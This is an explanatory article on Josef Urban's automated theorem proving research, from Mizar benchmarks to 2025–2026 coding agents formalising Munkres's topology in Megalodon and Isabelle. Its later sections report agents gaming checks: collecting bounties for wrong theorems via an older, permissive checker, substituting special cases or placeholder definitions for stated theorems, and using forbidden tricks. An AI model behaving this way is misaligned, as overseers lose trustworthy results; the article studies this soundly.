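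A later experiment largely removes this second doubt. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) ran a newer ENIGMA, which included Olšák's network, on 13,370 theorems that had since been added to the Mizar library. More than half contained terms that were not in ENIGMA's training data. ENIGMA proved 58% more of the 13,370 theorems than E's automatic mode did, close to its 56% gain on the library it had trained on. The network ignores names, so it can handle a new term if the formulas around it have a familiar structure.

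*Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021) describes a model that guides Vampire and evaluates each clause only by how Vampire derived it. The model is very fast because it ignores what the clause states.

### Translating LaTeX and inventing programs

To work on autoformalization, the group first needed matching informal and formal texts. The Flyspeck project offered only a few hundred matched sentences, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning by machine. Urban, Kaliszyk and their colleagues therefore generated more than a million pairs of their own by using a program to translate formal Mizar statements into informal LaTeX.

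They first trained statistical parsers on such data and used type checking and provers to reject wrong readings. In 2018 they tried neural networks built to translate between human languages. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, report that the best one produced the correct Mizar statement for 65.7% of the test sentences, and that at least one of their models was correct for 79.2%. They believed they were the first to use neural networks for formalisation.

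The results made Urban "quite optimistic", but the networks had only had to translate back the output of a program that always phrases things the same way, whereas mathematicians vary their wording and leave things out. *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar* (2019), by Wang, Kaliszyk, Brown and Urban, then compared three translation models, including one that learns without matched pairs. In January 2023 Urban said he was "almost convinced" that autoformalization of large parts of mathematics would arrive "within a decade or two".

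The translators also produced unplanned results, since a wrong translation of a sentence is still a formal statement and may be an interesting conjecture. Urban and his colleagues began to use language models to propose conjectures, premises and whole proofs.

Gauthier took the idea of invention furthest, with a system that writes programs for the sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. If a program reproduces the listed numbers, it counts as a possible explanation of the sequence, and the system learns from it before writing more. By early 2023 Gauthier and Urban had about a million such programs for thousands of sequences, including more than twenty for the primes. Some were wrong, such as a test for primes that checks whether n divides 2ⁿ − 2, which is true of every prime but also of some composite numbers, the first being 341. Urban planned to use provers to establish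 which of the different-looking programs for a sequence are equivalent.

### The Mizar results of 2021

Between April 2020 and September 2021, the group repeatedly ran its provers and premise selectors over the whole Mizar library and trained on more than three million of the resulting proofs. The group used the same version of the library that Kaliszyk and Urban had used in 2013.

This work produced two figures, which Urban usually rounds to 75% and 60%. The first, 75.5%, is the share of theorems that any method proved in any run, whether a human or a machine chose the premises. The second, 58.4%, is the share of 2,896 test theorems that the system proved using only machine-chosen premises, with 420 seconds of processor time per theorem. Kaliszyk and Urban had used the same time limit in 2013.

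| Year | Proved by any method in any run | Proved with machine-chosen premises in 420 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 56% | 40.6% |
| 2021 | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| 2024 | 80.7% | no new figure |

Machine-chosen premises sometimes work better than the author's. One Mizar theorem states that if a prime m divides the nth Fibonacci number and n is prime, then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The human proof takes 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers could not reproduce it. But the premise selector found an earlier lemma that the greatest common divisor of two Fibonacci numbers is the Fibonacci number whose index is the greatest common divisor of their indices. Because n is prime, it shares no factor with any smaller index k. If m divided both the nth and kth Fibonacci numbers, it would therefore divide the first, which is impossible because the first is 1.

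The rise from 40.6% to 58.4% is a relative gain of 44%, a little short of the 50% promised for the ERC project, and on a different library from the two named there. The comparison with 2013 is slightly generous to the newer systems for two reasons. Most of the newer premise selectors could learn from proofs that come later in the library than the theorem being proved, which the 2013 ones could not, although Jakubův and colleagues found that this makes only a small difference. The newer experiments also used graphics processors to run the neural networks.

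One of Urban's 2014 bets set a halfway target for 2024 of automatically proving 60% of the Mizar and Flyspeck theorems in the same setting as in 2014. Jakubův and colleagues call this part of the bet "largely completed", with newer hardware as the main caveat. That is fair for Mizar, where they came within two percentage points of the target. For Flyspeck, they rely on TacticToe's 66%, but TacticToe achieved this on the HOL4 library.

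### Above 80% in 2024, and the 2013 forecast

By 2021 the provers had failed on 14,163 Mizar problems. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024), Jakubův, Janota and Urban tried to solve these with cvc5, a solver to which Janota contributes. cvc5 takes a general statement ("for every x, ..."), substitutes particular terms for x, and checks whether the resulting statements contradict one another. If they do not, it tries more terms.

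Work with the prover cvc5 solved 3,021 of the remaining problems, raising the total to 46,738 out of 57,880, or 80.7%. About half of the new solutions could be found with strategies that cvc5 already used in competitions, so much of the gain came from trying a different kind of prover. The rest needed new strategies, invented by a successor to BliStr, or a different formulation or choice of premises.

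These theorems were not easy. Their human proofs average 41 lines, and 127 of them run to more than 100. One concerns a puzzle of Kazimierz Kuratowski's, in which repeatedly taking closures and complements of any set in a topological space produces at most 14 different sets. The theorem states that applying either operation to any of these 14 sets gives one of the 14, and its Mizar proof takes 131 lines. Many cvc5 strategies could prove it, though E and Vampire had failed. Jakubův, Janota and Urban suspect that its mixture of equations and many separate cases makes it hard for provers like E and Vampire.

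The total measures something different from the 80% that Urban forecast in 2013, though the figures look similar. He based that forecast on results with machine-chosen premises, while most of the 2024 runs used premises from the human proofs, in a form more helpful than the proof author's own list. The group had split each human proof into steps, proved as many steps as it could automatically, and kept mainly the premises that those step proofs needed. The total also includes results from runs with machine-chosen premises, without separating them.

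The resources also differed. A single run could last 600 seconds, a problem counted as solved if any of very many runs succeeded, and the servers were far newer than those of 2013. The result meets only one of Urban's conditions, the one about the library, because the group used the 2013 version of Mizar. It does not cover Flyspeck.

The 2024 result therefore does not fulfil the forecast. The comparable figure is the 58.4% from 2021, and even that relied on newer hardware. But Urban set the deadline at 2033. The Mizar figure rose by about 18 points in the first eight years and must rise another 22 in the remaining twelve to meet the forecast. That is a slower pace, although the remaining theorems are harder.

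### Doubts about the return to Prague

When Hosni asked Urban in January 2023 about his return to Prague, he replied that "the jury is still out on whether it was a good move". He said the years of the ERC project were probably the most intense of his academic life. Besides doing research, he had helped to build up CIIRC and "occasionally defend the existence of" the institute, and had reviewed about 100 proposals for the Czech Science Foundation over four years.

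Urban thought Czech academia had improved since he left Charles University in 2009, but he still saw many problems in how the country runs and funds its universities, the largest being "disproportionate bureaucracy". He said that bringing in scientists with international experience "sounds nice", but not if they have little influence over the main problems. The Czech system he criticised had also channelled about €5 million to his group, though.

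That grant was due to end five months after the interview, and Urban named funding among his plans. Through CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, he was trying to persuade EU leaders to invest more in the field. He was also looking for alternatives to state-funded academia with several other AI researchers in Prague, and hoped in particular to attract private money for AI research.

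## A new institute and automatic formalization, 2025–2026

In September 2025 Urban and three colleagues founded a non-profit research institute in Prague and named it AI4REASON, after his first European project. Urban is its director, and Robert Veroff, an emeritus professor at the University of New Mexico, chairs its board. The other two founders, Stephan Schulz of DHBW Stuttgart, who wrote the prover E, and Cezary Kaliszyk, now at the University of Melbourne, also sit on the board.

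Urban had told Hosni that he hoped to attract private money. AI4REASON lists its first sponsors as Tomáš Mikolov, who did pioneering work on neural language models; Ben Goertzel, who campaigns for decentralised development of general AI; and EUReason, a Prague company that builds tools for formal mathematics. Christian Szegedy, one of Urban's co-authors on the 2016 paper about choosing premises, has also donated.

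Two separate public grants still fund Urban's research, both for projects called NextReason. One is an EXPRO grant from the Czech Science Foundation. CIIRC CTU describes EXPRO grants as meant for ambitious and risky projects by experienced researchers. In *NextReason*, it lists the grant's budget as CZK 49.5 million, about €2 million, for January 2025 to December 2029. All of the money goes to CIIRC, and Urban is the principal investigator.

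The other is an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council's 2024 call. CORDIS lists the host's address as Gothenburg, Sweden. The grant's aims overlap heavily with those of the 2015 project, but a newer aim is to have programs break hard problems into easier ones. The Swedish Research Council's *13 researchers in Sweden to receive an ERC Advanced Grant 2024* (2025) does not include Urban, so Gothenburg probably became the host later.

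His current post is less clear. Urban listed AI4REASON and the University of Gothenburg as his affiliations on his January 2026 paper about topology. In the version published that July, he added Chalmers University of Technology, which runs a joint computer science department with Gothenburg. A June job advertisement, the University of Gothenburg's *Researcher in theorem proving and AI* (2026), lists him as the contact for a post on the European project.

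Neither version of the paper lists the Czech Technical University as an affiliation, but AI4REASON's fundraising page still lists him as a "Distinguished Researcher" there. Both versions acknowledge the Czech grant, which runs at CIIRC until 2029, but two papers he co-wrote in March and April 2026 do not acknowledge it. It is unclear whether he has left CIIRC or has only stopped giving it as his affiliation.

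### A topology textbook in Megalodon

Urban had worked on autoformalization since 2014, and believes he probably coined the word. When companies with far more resources took up the subject after 2020, he turned mostly to other work. He occasionally gave ChatGPT a four-page paper on a Ramsey number to formalize, but found the chatbot poor at long tasks. In late 2025, Zar Goertzel, who had worked with him on the Mizar experiments of 2021, used a coding agent to formalize that paper in about 13,000 lines of Lean. A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself.

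Urban's next project, described in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026), began on 21 November 2025, when he set an agent to formalise the 241 pages on general topology in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*. The agent used Megalodon, a proof checker for set theory written by Chad Brown. Few people use Megalodon, so language models had been trained on little of it. Brown's library supplied basic set theory and the real numbers.

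The agent, mostly OpenAI's Codex running ChatGPT 5.2, read the textbook's LaTeX source and added definitions, theorems and proofs to one long file. It then ran Megalodon, which prints an error message if the file is incorrect and nothing otherwise, and fixed any errors. It could write "admit" as a placeholder for a proof it didn't have yet. Urban counted a theorem as fully proved only when neither its proof nor anything it relied on contained an admit.

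The agent would stop on its own after an hour or two at most, so Urban wrote a script that checked its screen every minute. If nothing had changed, the script typed the same short prompt, telling the agent to read the file of rules, follow it, and work as long as possible. He estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. Under the rules, the agent was not allowed to edit Brown's library and had to put famous theorems ahead of exercises. Unlike the learner in MaLARea, which retrained on each new batch of proofs, the language model never changed. Only the growing file, the agent's notes and its session history carried over from one run to the next.

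By 4 January 2026 the file had 160,000 lines and more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems. The agent had written about 130,000 of those lines since 22 December, after Urban moved from $20-a-month subscriptions to one at $200. He puts the cost of the two weeks at about $100, half the monthly fee, but a tool that estimates the cost of individual calls to the model showed a running total of more than $2,500. Urban wondered whether the AI companies were fighting for subscribers or overcharging their business customers.

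### Twelve terms of an infinite sum

The longest proof in the file is for the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, which states that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space can be extended continuously to the whole space. A space is normal if any two disjoint closed sets lie inside disjoint open sets.

Suppose the function takes values between −1 and 1. The standard proof starts with a continuous function on the whole space that differs from the original by at most 2/3 wherever the original is defined. It then approximates the remaining error in the same way, which reduces the error to at most (2/3)², and repeats this step indefinitely. The sum of all these approximations is the extension.

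The agent wrote out the first twelve corrections. That still leaves an error of up to (2/3)¹², or about 0.008, and no finite number of terms would remove it. To take the limit, the agent needed facts about uniform convergence. Its version of those facts depended on complete metric spaces, which Munkres defines eight sections after Tietze's theorem. When the agent first tried to move the material earlier in the file, Megalodon rejected the file because it used a term before defining it. The agent eventually moved the material and finished the proof, about 20 hours after Urban had told it to work on nothing else. The proof has 10,369 lines. Urban says the twelve-term detour produced about 6,000 lines that were of no use to the proof, but he also regards the missing material as a gap in the textbook that could hold up a human.

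The agent also tended to look for easy lemmas. When Urban told it to finish another theorem, Urysohn's lemma, before doing anything else, it tried tricks that the rules forbade, and he had to tell it to obey the rules as well. Once it went back to an old version of the file and lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. Urban then added a rule that it must justify any backup smaller than the previous one.

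The most serious fault was that the agent sometimes wrote a placeholder definition or stated a special case instead of the general theorem. Megalodon cannot detect this, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. For example, Munkres proves that the product of finitely many compact spaces is compact, but the formal theorem covers only two spaces. Urban had ChatGPT assess 30 major results and warned that its verdicts might be wrong. Its assessment of this one mentioned a "nontrivial induction", although a theorem about two spaces has no number of factors to do induction on. The general case follows easily here, but the error shows that such an assessment is a weak check.

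### Four agents and a market

By mid-February 2026 the topology file had passed 350,000 lines and was still unfinished. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) tried to go faster by setting four agents to work on the book's remaining 200 pages, which cover algebraic topology. They borrowed the idea of bounties for proofs from Hales, who had offered them in the Flyspeck project.

A single agent first wrote 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements without proofs and estimated the effort each proof would take. These estimates set the bounties, which totalled 45,000 simulated dollars. The four agents then competed for them. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying a tenth of its bounty, and could offer bounties of its own for lemmas.

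In 63 hours the agents added about 100,000 lines, or 39,000 a day, compared with 7,000 a day for the single agent. Brown and colleagues call the comparison rough. The four agents also ran newer models, so competition and parallel work cannot account for the whole difference.

The agents sometimes cooperated. One agent proved that the fundamental group, which describes the loops in a space, is a group, using 11 minor theorems that another agent had stated and proved without a bounty. But when one agent had almost finished a 3,716-line proof without reserving the theorem, another replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty. A third agent collected bounties for wrong theorems by running the wrong version of Megalodon. Brown and colleagues then reset that agent's balance and tightened the checks. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, calls this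 a "rule exploit" and says the agent had found an older, more permissive checker.

To stop agents from making theorems easier, Brown and colleagues had fixed all the statements and definitions in advance. This also fixed the mistakes. The file defined cosine and sine as any pair of continuous functions satisfying these conditions:

- cos 0 = 1 and sin 0 = 0
- cos² x + sin² x = 1
- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
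- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The real cosine and sine satisfy this definition, but so do the constant functions 1 and 0. With those constants, the point (cos x, sin x) never moves, so nobody could prove from the definition that it travels round a circle. The agents failed to prove that the fundamental group of the circle is the integers, which count how many times a loop winds round it. Brown and colleagues suspect that the definition was partly why. The agents relied on this unproved result in their proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves some point where it is.

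### The same book in Isabelle

Automated provers, the subject of most of Urban's career, had contributed almost nothing so far. Megalodon has a hammer, but the agents hardly used it. Unlike Isabelle's Sledgehammer, it does not select premises or turn a prover's answer into a proof in its own system. Urban had helped add learned premise selection to Sledgehammer, among other tools, in his Nijmegen years.

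*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026), which Urban co-wrote, describes a second formalisation of the general topology chapters. After some failures, the team required the agent to write only the outline of each proof, with the placeholder "sorry" at every step. Sledgehammer then tried to prove all the steps in one pass, and the agent split any that remained unproved into smaller ones. Over 24 working days, from 2 March to 3 April, this produced 85,472 lines and 806 proved results, with no placeholders left.

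People supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. In the second phase, they typed 129 of the 764 prompts by hand, 59 of them corrections, and the script sent the rest. In one correction, they told the agent to "stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

The two versions differ greatly in length, but line counts are a poor guide to how much mathematics a file contains:

| Theorem | Megalodon, the theorem's own proof | Isabelle, the theorem's own proof | Isabelle, whole section with lemmas |
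|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn's lemma | 2,964 | 287 | 3,126 |
| Urysohn metrization theorem | 2,174 | 1,196 | 3,373 |
| Tietze extension theorem | 10,369 | 324 | 3,597 |

The Isabelle proof of Urysohn's lemma looks ten times shorter than the Megalodon proof because the agent moved most of the work into separate lemmas. With those included, it is slightly longer. Proof length also depends on the library. Paulson used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the metrization theorem in 275 lines because he built on Isabelle's existing topology definitions and lemmas, while the agent in the larger experiment chose to define everything from scratch.

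Bryant and colleagues attribute the absence of gaps largely to Sledgehammer and call this perhaps the cleanest comparison between two systems so far. It is still not very clean, because although ChatGPT 5.2 did the first phase of both versions, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 filled the last 51 gaps in the Isabelle version. The Megalodon version also includes exercises, which the Isabelle version mostly omits. Kaliszyk reported in July that the Megalodon version had also been finished "after a few months".

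Bryant and colleagues also had people review the Isabelle text, checking the first three chapters in detail and samples of the rest. They found that the definition of a topology, on which everything else depends, was too weak. A topology on a set is a collection of its subsets, called open sets, that obeys certain rules. The agent's definition did not require the open sets to be subsets of the space, so a space containing only the point 0 could have {1} as an open set.

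They conclude that no proved theorem is wrong, because each one states its assumptions explicitly. Those assumptions use the same weak definition of a topology, but a theorem that holds for too wide a class of spaces still holds for the proper ones. The weak definition matters more in theorems whose conclusion is that something is a topology, because they prove less than Munkres does. Some statements were also incomplete. The theorem on products of compact spaces again covered only two spaces, and one lemma with a Munkres number only restated the definition of connectedness. Bryant and colleagues describe the result as "correct but rough" and estimate that an expert could clean it up in days rather than weeks.

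### The forecasts on formalization

In 2014 Urban had offered to bet that within 25 years computers would find the correct formal meaning of half the main statements in master's-level textbooks. The agents almost certainly passed the halfway mark for this book, 13 years before the deadline, though one book cannot settle a bet about textbooks in general. The Isabelle version has a counterpart for all 156 numbered results in the chapters it covers, and the reviewers describe only some of those they checked as incomplete or mislabelled.

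Urban now calls the 25-year horizon "conservative". He recalls that after his 2018 experiments with neural translation, he began to believe autoformalization would become usable much sooner. In January 2023 he gave Hosni a more cautious forecast, that large parts of mathematics would be formalised "within a decade or two". That means between 2033 and 2043, a range that includes the original deadline of 2039. The two accounts are compatible, because formalising large parts of mathematics is a higher bar than being usable, but the 2023 forecast gives little sign that he expected a breakthrough within three years.

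In January 2026, after the topology experiment, Urban wrote that formalization "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026", whichever proof assistant people used. He also thought it "quite possible" that most reasonably well-written textbooks and papers would be autoformalized that year, though he said there might be limits. He kept the first forecast in the version he published at the *17th International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving* (2026), held in Lisbon in July.

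Urban was largely right that formalization would become easy. The agents formalized Munkres's chapters in two very different systems for a few hundred dollars in subscriptions. Bryant and colleagues report that Harrison was using a similar approach in HOL Light on topology and a whole probability theory textbook. AI companies soon went well beyond textbooks. Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and in October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills thousands of pages.

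Formalisation will almost certainly not be ubiquitous by the end of 2026. Each of these projects covers one book, one theorem or one field, and together they cover a tiny fraction of mathematical writing, leaving most textbooks and papers unformalised. Newer systems also still involve people. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a human supervisor directs a pool of agents working in Lean. *Megrez* (November 2026) describes a system for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, in which a mathematician supplies the textbook statements and reviews their formal versions, the step at which Urban's agents made the mistakes that no checker could catch.

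In July, Kaliszyk listed "ugly" formal proofs among the unsolved problems, along with the question of whether an autoformalized text makes sense. Urban concluded in the topology paper that the future of the field seemed "quite open and democratic", because his method had worked with an almost unknown proof assistant and a subscription anyone could buy. He aimed this partly at "fundamentalists" who favour one popular proof assistant, which he did not name. But the method depends on commercial models. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the agent condenses its history by a method that Urban believes is proprietary, and he found the results unpredictable. Twice the session became too large to continue, and he got it running again only by replacing its history with a copy from 18 December.
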